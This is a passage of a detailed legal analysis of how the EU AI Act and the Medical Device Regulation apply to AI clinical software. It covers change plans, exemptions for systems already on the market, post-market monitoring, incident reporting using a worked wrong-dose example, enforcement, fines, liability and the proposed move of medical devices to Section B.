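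The first company then recalibrates its system on newer data, under a plan it declared in advance, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly patients. By itself this is an improvement and probably not a substantial modification. But if some elderly patients now fall into a lower risk class, the ward system will wait longer before it raises an alarm for them, although its maker changed nothing and tested it on the old scores. No single change plan covers this. Only the hospital knows how the systems are connected, and it may not have the staff to retest all four. Each maker's plan should at least require it to notify customers when the distribution of its system's outputs shifts, so that hospitals know when to check.

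Some researchers doubt that planning is the right approach even for one product. In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should focus less on planning for future changes to the algorithm and more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment. They have a point, because a plan covers only the changes somebody thought of, and a model can get worse without any update if the patient population changes. But monitoring finds harm after it has happened, and it is slow to detect rare errors. A hospital would need to review thousands of recommendations to notice that severe errors had doubled from 0.4% to 0.8%. Example A needs both testing before release and monitoring for drift afterwards, because they solve different problems.

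Agents are even harder to regulate because their makers can't list in advance the sequences of steps they may take. *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues, 2025) argues that device law was built for static products with narrow tasks and close human oversight. As a short-term option, the paper discusses enforcement discretion, where an authority accepts that a product is a device but chooses not to enforce some requirements. For the medium term, it considers voluntary alternative pathways that rely more on performance in real use. Its most ambitious idea is to treat agents somewhat like medical trainees, who gain autonomy in stages as they prove themselves.

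Enforcement discretion suits the FDA better than the EU, because the FDA has often used it, while authorities in 27 EU countries would have to hold back in the same way. It would also remove checks from the products we know least about. The alternative pathways depend on good data from hospitals, and a company with a poor product has little reason to volunteer for them.

Existing law could allow a tool to gain autonomy in stages, as a trainee doctor does. The maker of Example A could ask a notified body to assess three levels at once: the software first only suggests blood tests, then orders them after a doctor's click, then orders routine ones by itself. The plan would set the evidence required for each step. The comparison with trainees is weaker for agents, because a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight, and the old model's record of safe work would not show that the new one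 is safe. A fault in a widely used agent would also appear everywhere on the same day, whereas a trainee's mistake stays in one hospital. The agent would therefore have to return to an earlier stage after every model swap, which would make staged autonomy less attractive to the companies it is meant to help.

### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, high-risk systems put on the market before the high-risk duties start are exempt from those duties until their design changes significantly. For Example A, the duties start on 2 August 2028. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. This limit could affect many European hospitals because they are public bodies, but the Act does not say whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

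Under the amendment's preamble, the exemption lets a company that has lawfully supplied a single unit before the start date keep selling the same type and model without a new certificate, as long as the design stays the same. Supplying a system to one hospital in July 2028 would therefore allow the company to sell it to two hundred others in 2029. This is broader than the Medical Device Coordination Group's 2025 interpretation, which applied "placing on the market" to each individual product, so that every copy sold after the start date would have to comply. The words "type and model" appear only in the preamble, so a court could still read the article more narrowly, but the legislators' intention is clear.

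The cut-off date was also in doubt for a while. Slaughter and May warned in *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* that the exemption still referred to 2 August 2026, which would have excluded systems launched during the postponement. The final text refers instead to the date when Chapter III applies. Parts of that chapter apply on different dates, but the preamble refers to the date when "the relevant provisions" apply, which for these systems must mean December 2027 or August 2028.

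The preamble of the original Act treats a significant change in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment. This leaves a gap for older, exempt systems, because they never had an assessment under the AI Act. The company could argue that a change plan in its MDR file should count. An authority might answer that nobody had checked that plan against the Act's requirements, and this seems the stronger position.

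The rule rewards a company that releases its product early and then doesn't change it. HumanXAI (2026), a blog, reports the criticism that this encourages companies to deploy before the deadline, especially those facing the heaviest duties. The incentive not to improve the product may be worse. A company that finds a more accurate model in 2029 would have to weigh the benefit to patients against the cost of full compliance with the Act, while a competitor that kept its old model would avoid that cost.

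Some exemption is defensible. Without one, hospitals might have to switch off lawful, certified devices on a single day in August 2028, when notified bodies would be least able to cope. The MDR also still obliges manufacturers to correct unsafe devices, even if doing so ends their exemption. But the legislators could have set an end date for private buyers' systems too, as they did for those of public authorities.

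For products like Example A, the exemption may not last long. Once the supplier retires the model, the company has to replace it, and the replacement will very likely be a significant change. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can avoid this by keeping the same version for as long as customers will buy it. A private hospital that buys such a product in 2030 may get a language model that is several years old, from a provider with no duty under the AI Act to keep logs or test for bias. The hospital can still demand both in the contract.

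## Monitoring the tool in use, reporting incidents and facing enforcement

Some faults in Example A, the emergency-department software, will appear only after hospitals start using it. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for such faults throughout a system's life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Both articles already formally apply because the 2026 amendment did not postpone them. But they cover only high-risk systems, so they have no practical effect until the classification rules start to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

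### What Article 72 adds to device surveillance

The provider must collect and analyse performance data from deployers and other sources, and check whether the system still meets the Act's technical requirements. It must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The MDR already requires device makers to have a surveillance plan and, for classes IIb and III, a safety report that they update at least once a year. Article 72 lets these makers add the AI elements to their existing plan if the result protects people equally well.

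According to MDCG, the major change is that makers must, where relevant, monitor how their product interacts with other AI systems. Suppose a hospital uses another company's language model to write up consultations, and an update makes that model drop "no longer" from "no longer takes warfarin". Example A would then give worse advice even though nobody had changed it. Its maker could detect this by recording which notes a machine wrote and comparing Example A's error rates on those notes with its error rates on the rest.

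The provider must collect data but has no clear right to demand a hospital's records. The hospital must monitor the software and pass on relevant findings, a narrower duty than handing over its logs. The provider should therefore secure access to pseudonymised logs in the sales contract.

The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The European Parliament and Council replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. That may be too late for Example A, whose maker might have to submit its plan to a notified body in early 2027.

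### What the maker can measure

The cheapest measure is the override rate, the share of proposals that doctors reject. A sudden rise deserves investigation, but a steady rate proves little. In this invented example, the software gets worse while doctors grow more trusting:

| Per 2,000 proposals | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong proposals that doctors reject | 65 | 70 |
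| Right proposals that doctors reject | 95 | 90 |
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong proposals that doctors accept | 35 | 130 |

The override rate is the same in both columns, but almost four times as many wrong proposals get through.

Expert review of a random sample can reveal this, because the reviewers judge the proposal instead of the doctor's reaction to it. If 1.2% of proposals were harmful at launch, the company would need to review about 660 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled (with a one-sided test at the 5% level). At five minutes a case, the review would take a doctor 55 hours. A company with twenty hospitals could take 33 cases from each, but it would then miss a problem confined to one of them.

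The company can also rerun a fixed set of test cases every week, which is the best way to notice that a supplier has changed the model without saying so. If the software still gets the fixed cases right but does worse on the live sample, the cause is more likely to be new kinds of patients or notes than the model. Answers vary a little from run to run, so the company first has to establish the normal range. It must also remove cases that a guideline change has made outdated, or the software will be marked wrong for following the new guideline.

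As in testing before release, the company should review more cases from small patient groups than a random sample would include, so that it can measure results for each group. If 5% of patients are children, a random sample of 660 cases contains only about 33 children.

Monitoring helps only if somebody has to act on the results. A good plan specifies in advance which results trigger an investigation, which require the company to switch off a function, and who decides.

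### Which incidents a provider must report

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms below. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm or probably did. The table gives the reporting deadlines, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

| Harm | Time limit under Article 73 |
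|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several member states | 2 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first if it needs more time to investigate.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains these terms. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version after the consultation closed in November 2025, but the draft still seems to be the latest version. It counts a longer hospital stay as serious harm. It also accepts indirect causes, such as a wrong image analysis that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, so a provider can't avoid reporting just because a doctor made the decision. The draft excludes harm from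 users' "unexpected errors", but providers should expect a rushed doctor to accept a plausible wrong dose, since the Act requires them to design against over-reliance.

For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights law. The draft narrows this further, to breaches that significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale. Reports of injuries and deaths go through the MDR's own vigilance system. Its reporting deadlines are similar: 15 days in general, 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 2 for a serious threat to public health.

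Patients lose little from this division, because the MDR also covers incidents that *might* have led to serious harm, which the AI Act's definition does not. If a pharmacist stops a lethal dose, the incident may still have to be reported under the MDR. The drawback is that nobody may connect related errors in different systems. National authorities must pass AI Act reports to the Commission, but if the same language model causes errors in a medical device and in an emergency-call system, only the errors in the second may reach the Commission that way.

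The draft is less convincing on critical infrastructure. It says that AI providers in this area need to report only fundamental rights breaches, because other EU laws already require incident reports. But those laws mostly bind the operator, such as a gas network, while Article 73(9) gives the exemption to providers who are subject to equivalent duties. The company that sells Example B, the control-room software, usually has no such duties. Elsewhere, the draft treats severe, irreversible disruptions as incidents that the AI provider must report. Until the Commission resolves this inconsistency, the company should plan to report within two days.

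### One wrong dose and the reports it requires

Suppose that in late 2028 an ambulance crew gives a patient a full dose of a blood thinner and records it in a free-text note. Example A processes the note but misses the dose and proposes another, which the doctor accepts. The patient bleeds heavily and spends nine extra days in hospital, but recovers.

| Who | What they owe | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Tell the software company, then any importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately, which the draft reads as within 24 hours |
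| Software company | Report a serious incident to the national device authority under the MDR | Immediately, and within 10 or 15 days |
| Software company | Send a safety notice to every hospital with the same fault, if it takes corrective action | Without delay |
| Software company | Report under the AI Act | Only if the fault also breaches fundamental rights law |
| Model supplier | Report to the AI Office, if its model has systemic risk and contributed to a serious incident | Without undue delay |

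The hospital's duty to tell the authority comes from Article 26, which does not contain the exception for medical devices. Read literally, the AI Act requires the hospital, but not the software company, to report an injury. This should cause little trouble, because the device authority normally supervises the product under both laws.

Under the draft, if the provider does not answer the hospital within 24 hours, the hospital takes on the provider's reporting duties. Small software providers therefore need someone on call at weekends.

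The company has 10 days to report if the deterioration was "unanticipated" and 15 if it was not. It had listed overlooked facts as a hazard in its risk file, which supports the 15-day deadline, but reporting within 10 days would be safer.

The company will want to fix the fault at once. Both laws forbid it to alter the product during its investigation in a way that could obscure the cause before it has informed the authority. The European Commission counts software updates, configuration changes and modified logs among such alterations. The company needs only to inform the authority, not to wait for permission. It can save a complete copy of the software and logs, notify the authority the same day, and then switch off proposals for blood thinners. It should also ask the supplier to keep the model version available. (A permanent fix may need a new assessment if it is a substantial modification.)

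The company then searches its logs for similar cases. If the software misses doses mostly in notes written in a minority language, and this has happened in hospitals across a region, the fault may amount to ethnic discrimination in healthcare. The company would then probably have to file the AI Act report as well.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published a separate form on 4 November 2025 for model suppliers to report incidents involving models with systemic risk. A supplier may never hear about the bleeding unless the software company tells it, so the contract between them should require the company to do so.

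### Who enforces the Act

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. They can demand documents and data, test a product, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. For products under Section A laws, the authority that already supervises the product normally takes on this role, so Example A's maker will deal with the same device authority as before.

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to evaluate these models and restrict their access to the market since 2 August 2026. It has started by requesting information. In November, according to Uuk, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and where they had affected the EU.

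Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office also has exclusive power over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. There are exceptions, including products under Annex I laws and safety components in critical infrastructure:

| System | Who supervises the system |
|---|---|
| Example A, built on a bought-in model | National device authority |
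| Diagnostic software from a company that also made the model | National device authority |
| Emergency-call assistant from a company that also made the model, if it is not a medical device | AI Office |
| Example B in a critical gas network, whoever made the model | National authority |

The AI Office supervises the model in all four cases. An investigation of the wrong dose could therefore involve two authorities, one that can examine the software and another that can question the model's supplier.

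The AI Office also has exclusive power over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and the exception for Annex I products does not cover this AI. Read literally, the rule would have the AI Office supervise a certified symptom checker inside a very large search engine, although a device authority would still apply the MDR to it.

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can start infringement proceedings against those that did not. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list. The Danish newspaper B.T. reported in August 2026 that Denmark had still not designated its national supervisor (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*).

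Countries have also organised their authorities differently. Cyprus gave all the main roles to its Commissioner of Communications, while Finland spread them over several authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland had designated some 15 authorities by September 2025. Example A is least affected by the delays because every country already has a device authority, though its staff may know little about language models. The makers of Example B and the emergency-call assistant may not know which authority to contact.

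### Fines

Article 99 sets maximum fines, and member states write the detailed rules. The percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two limits in each row and smaller companies face the lower, except that small mid-caps face the higher limit for banned practices.

| Breach | General maximum | Small company, €4 million turnover | Small mid-cap, €120 million | Large company, €2 billion |
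|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €280,000 | €35 million | €140 million |
| Most high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% | €120,000 | €3.6 million | €60 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% | €40,000 | €1.2 million | €20 million |

If the maker of Example A is a small company, it probably has more to fear from an order to withdraw its only product than from a €120,000 fine. A public hospital may face no fine, because each member state decides whether to fine public bodies.

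The middle row does not directly cover a failure to report an incident, because Article 99(4) does not list Article 73. It does cover a provider that has no monitoring system or reporting procedure, since Article 17 requires both. If a company has the procedure but ignores it, the penalty depends on national law. However, the European Parliament and Council let the AI Office fine breaches of any applicable provision in its own cases.

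### Liability to the injured patient

Fines go to the state, so the patient who bled would have to claim compensation separately. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes this easier for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, however it is supplied, and makes the manufacturer liable for injury caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. The patient must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, and the directive's preamble extends this to products that lack legally required logging. Once the high-risk duties start, the company could lose the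 case because logs are missing. The company also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. The model supplier may be liable too, as the manufacturer of a defective component, and neither company can exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

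## Preparing for the proposal to move medical devices to Section B

The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply directly to Example A, the emergency-department software, only if the medical device regulations stay in Section A of Annex I. The Commission proposed moving them to Section B on 16 December 2025 in COM(2025) 1023, a broader reform of medical device law. Parliament and Council have not agreed on the proposal yet, so a company that starts work today may be preparing for duties that will never apply to it.

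### What would stop applying

Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body would still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but, as with machinery, almost none of the high-risk duties would apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission would gain the power to add requirements to Annex I of the MDR, which sets out the safety and performance that devices must achieve. When adding requirements for high-risk AI, it would have to "take into account" Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act.

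| Duty under the AI Act | What would remain after the move | Could it return through device law? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical requirements (Articles 8 to 15) | What the MDR already requires | Yes, in whatever form the Commission chooses |
| Quality management (Article 17) | The MDR's own rules | Perhaps, but the proposal doesn't mention it |
| Cooperation from the model supplier (Article 25) | Only the general duties of model suppliers | Doubtful |
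| The hospital's duties (Article 26) | National law and the instructions for use | Doubtful |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | The MDR's own system | Little need, except for fundamental rights |

The Commission would have much more freedom with medical devices than it has with machinery. It would act "where needed", with no deadline, whereas for machinery it must adopt AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

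Articles 25 and 26 are the hardest to replace, because Annex I of the MDR sets requirements for devices, and neither a hospital nor a model supplier is the manufacturer of Example A. In the 2026 amendment, legislators barred the Commission from limiting Article 26 for medical devices, so it would be odd if they now dropped the whole article. The manufacturer would also lose the legal claim to its supplier's help that Article 25 gives it.

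An injured patient would also be in a weaker position, because missing logs can help prove a defect under the new Product Liability Directive only if the law required those logs.

Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, "only" certain provisions apply to high-risk products under Section B. Read literally, this would exempt a class IIa chatbot, but not a class I chatbot, from having to tell patients that it is an AI. Legislators are unlikely to want this, and one sentence in the final text could prevent it. A device that ranks emergency patients might keep its AI Act duties through Annex III, but the law leaves unclear how Annex III and Section B interact.

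### When the requirements could return

The move would take effect on the day the reform enters into force, but the Commission would not get its new power until six months later. If the reform entered into force on 1 October 2027, the Commission could add AI requirements from 1 April 2028, four months before the high-risk duties would have started for devices. It would still have to adopt a delegated act and give Parliament and Council time to object, so the requirements would probably start later than those duties would have.

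Patients wouldn't lose any protection before 2 August 2028, because the high-risk duties don't apply to devices until then. Any gap in protection would start on that date and last until the Commission's requirements applied. The Commission could issue common specifications under the MDR in the meantime, but these mainly explain how to meet existing requirements.

### How a lower class can end high-risk status

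The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) contain a new Rule 11. The current rule puts software that informs medical decisions in class IIa unless a higher class applies. The new rule would start such software at class I and raise its class according to how serious the patient's situation is and how strongly the software steers the decision. It closely follows the table in the existing guidance, except that software which only drives or informs clinical management in a non-serious situation would fall from class IIa to class I.

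The wording is unclear on this point. It assigns class IIa to output intended for a condition "in a non-serious situation", without saying that the software must diagnose or treat. Read literally, it would keep nearly all software in class IIa or higher. The more lenient reading is probably right, because the European Commission lists software among the products whose class would fall. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, reports that experts at a February conference expected the changes to clarify classification. The draft needs another edit to make this point clear.

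On the lenient reading, the results for Example A and three milder versions would be:

| Version | Class now | Proposed class | High-risk under Article 6(1) after the reform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | IIb or III | IIb or III | Yes |
| Lists treatment options for rheumatoid arthritis, and a specialist chooses | IIa | IIa | Yes |
| Diagnoses mild skin complaints | IIa | IIa | Yes |
| Lists treatment options for hay fever and mild acne, and a GP chooses | IIa | I | No |

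Example A would gain some certainty, because a notified body could no longer rely on the words "may cause" in the current rule and ignore the guidance. The two sides could still disagree about whether the software diagnoses patients or only drives their care, but the reform would let the national authority that supervises the notified body settle such disputes.

The rules for the hay fever tool would change the most. In class I, it would not need assessment by a notified body, so it would no longer meet the second condition of Article 6(1), even if Parliament and Council kept medical devices in Section A. Any AI requirements the Commission later wrote for high-risk devices would probably not cover it. The maker would still need clinical evidence under the MDR, but nobody outside the company would have to check that evidence before the tool went on sale.

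That seems acceptable for hay fever, but it would be much less acceptable for a tool that suggested treatments for "mild headaches", because a few of those patients have bleeding in the brain. Classification under the proposed rule depends on the situation the software is intended for, but a language model will also receive notes about patients who turn out to be seriously ill. A maker who wants class I should therefore define the permitted conditions narrowly and test how often the software recognises a patient whose condition falls outside them.

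### Updates, audits and hospital-built tools

The proposal would fix one of the MDR's problems with software updates. Notified bodies would have to sort changes into three groups: changes the maker need not report, changes it must report, and changes that need prior approval. Where appropriate, the maker and the notified body would also agree on a predetermined change control plan, and the maker could then carry out the planned changes without informing the notified body first.

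Unlike Article 43(4) of the AI Act, this option isn't limited to systems that continue to learn. It could cover a planned switch to a later version of the language model in Example A. The company would no longer have to assess each change under two laws if devices moved to Section B, but if they stayed in Section A, it would still need to know whether the same plan is valid under the AI Act. The draft doesn't specify what a plan must contain or how large a change it may permit, so notified bodies would probably disagree at first.

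Other parts of the reform would reduce outside checks after certification:

- Certificates would normally have no expiry date, and notified bodies would review them periodically instead.
- Surveillance audits could take place every two years instead of every year if there were no safety concerns.
- Notified bodies would make unannounced visits only when they had a reason.
- Makers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report some serious incidents.

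Each of these is defensible for a product that rarely changes. For Example A, their effects would combine, because a company with a broad change plan could replace the model twice before the next audit. When the notified body agrees to the plan, it should ask the company to submit test results for every model change rather than wait for a periodic summary.

The proposal would give hospitals that build their own tools more freedom. A hospital could go on making and using its tool for up to ten years after learning of an equivalent product on the market. It could also pass the tool to another hospital if patient safety or public health justified this. The move to Section B would at least remove an inconsistency, though it would do so by lowering the protection for the certified product. Neither that product nor the hospital's own tool would be subject to the AI Act's technical duties.

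### Where the proposal stands

Parliament has already tried once to move medical devices to Section B. On 26 March 2026 it adopted its amendments to the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026). According to *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary by the Portuguese innovation institute IPN, Amendment 44 would have moved the Section A laws. The final compromise moved only machinery. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the resulting framework for medical devices is still "a dual one".

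The separate reform of device law is now the main route for the move. According to the Council of the European Union (2026), the public health committee leads Parliament's work on it, with the German member Oliver Schenk as rapporteur, and the internal market committee gives an opinion. The health committee voted on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the committee's changes "largely retain the original proposal".

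Early accounts of the vote do not include the committee's wording on AI. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, responded the same day by warning about exemptions from the AI Act. This suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B in some form, but it is weak evidence of the details.

No vote of the full Parliament had been reported by 5 December. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) had announced a December vote, but this may have meant the committee's. The Council does not seem to have published a position on moving medical devices. It agreed earlier this year to leave them in Section A, perhaps because it was reluctant to move them, or perhaps because the negotiators left the question to this reform. Parliament and Council still have to agree on a common text, so the committee vote changes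 nothing for companies yet.

### Whether the move would remove duplication

The Commission argues that applying both laws could create overlaps and stifle innovation. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the device makers' association MedTech Europe wants AI requirements included in the MDR and IVDR, where assessors can judge them in their clinical context. It gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer, whose maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor the product after sale. MedTech Europe therefore thinks a "separate conformity pathway" for the AI would add no meaningful safety check.

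The example is weak because Article 43(3) already makes the AI requirements part of the MDR assessment. The industry has a better argument about duplication outside the assessment. A manufacturer has to follow two sets of guidance and check every update against two definitions of a major change, and its notified body may need two designations.

Zanon Diaz and colleagues found that the requirements themselves overlap less, and Article 2(13) already lets the Commission remove real duplication. Under that article, a duty applies until the Commission shows that the MDR protects people equally well, whereas after a move to Section B, no such duty would apply until the Commission wrote one. This difference matters a good deal because the Commission is often late, as it was with the classification guidelines.

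Little evidence supports the claim about cost. The European Commission estimates savings of more than €3 billion a year, but that figure covers all the quantified measures in the reform, and the Commission did no impact assessment. A rough calculation suggests that the AI part is small. If the move saved €40,400 on each of 5,000 devices, using the top of the cost range that Mills attributes to the Commission, the total would be about €200 million, most of it a one-time saving. The true figure could be higher for products like Example A, but nobody has shown that it comes close to €3 billion a year.

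Avoiding delay is a more convincing reason for the move. Standards and qualified assessors are both scarce, so adding a second set of requirements in 2028 could keep useful devices off the market. But the move would solve only part of this problem, because the proposal's preamble would still require notified bodies to meet the AI Act's specific requirements on expertise. They would need to hire the specialists anyway, possibly before there were any AI requirements to assess devices against.

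### Whether patients would lose protection

*Medical AI at Risk* (2026), which the health advocacy group Health Action International wrote to oppose Parliament's earlier amendments, argues that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations. The argument also applies to the current proposal. It is right about the AI Act but is a weaker guide to patients' overall protection, because the MDR would still cover ordinary safety hazards. The main losses would be in bias testing and logging.

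Testing organisations object that the Commission's MDR reform would reduce both AI duties and outside checks. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* warned in September against using the reform to take medical devices out of the AI Act, and the association's earlier *Medizinprodukte* criticised the cuts to unannounced audits. TÜV-Verband's members have a financial interest, because they include notified bodies that charge for assessments. The combined reduction is still a reasonable concern for software that changes often.

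The German Medical Association (2026) makes the more limited request that the move take effect only once replacement rules for AI devices and for the deployment of AI systems are in force. Otherwise, it expects legal uncertainty and lower patient safety during the transition.

Supporters of the move accept much of this. MedTech Europe concedes that "the transition risk is real" and says the new requirements should reflect Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's high-risk chapter, whereas the Commission's text refers only to Section 2. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, supports the move but wants a timeline for bringing the high-risk duties into device law. Raposo's complaint about excessive demands supports a lighter regime. Gilbert, a specialist in device regulation quoted by Medical Device Network, welcomes AI rules inside the MDR but has a "major caveat" about whether and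 when they will come.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the final system than about who bears the risk of delay. Parliament and Council could postpone the move until equivalent requirements start to apply. Makers would still eventually get a single rulebook, and patients' protection would not depend on the Commission acting on time. The duties of hospitals and model suppliers would be harder to fit into device law, so the simplest solution would be to keep Articles 25 and 26 in force for medical devices.

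### What a maker can do now

Most of the expensive work on Example A is useful under either outcome:

| Work | If devices stay in Section A | If devices move to Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical testing, safe dose limits and the risk file | Required by both laws | Required by the MDR |
| Contract with the model supplier | Article 25 supports the maker's requests | More important, because Article 25 no longer helps |
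| Change plan for new model versions | May avoid a new assessment | May allow updates without prior notice |
| Logs of each proposal and the doctor's response | Required, at least in part | Useful for investigating incidents and answering claims |
| Bias tests and records of data sources | Required | Likely to return in some form |
| Additions to the quality system under Article 17 | Required | Possibly unnecessary |
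| Notified body with the AI Act code for generative AI | Required | Formal code possibly unnecessary, but expertise still needed |

The maker should start with the first five rows. It should work on logging early, because a company can't reconstruct advice that its software never recorded. It can briefly postpone the paperwork that only the AI Act requires, but a company that needs an AI-compliant certificate in August 2028 must apply for it without waiting for the reform to pass.

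Suppose the AI-only work costs €60,000, and being unprepared would delay a new version by six months and cost €500,000. The work is then worth doing if the chance that devices stay in Section A is above 12% (60,000 / 500,000). The chance is very probably higher than that, because there is no agreed text and the Council's position is uncertain. A company that has its MDR certificate and plans no significant changes for several years could reasonably spend less.

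The maker of the hay fever tool should plan for class IIa, because the current Rule 11 remains the law until a new one applies. It can keep the list of permitted conditions narrow so that the tool could move to class I later. It should not cancel its application to a notified body because of a draft.

A hospital buying Example A has the most reason not to rely on the proposal's outcome. It can use the purchase contract now to require logs, accuracy figures for each patient group and prompt notice of model changes. It can also train its doctors to check the system's suggestions, whether or not Article 26 ever applies.
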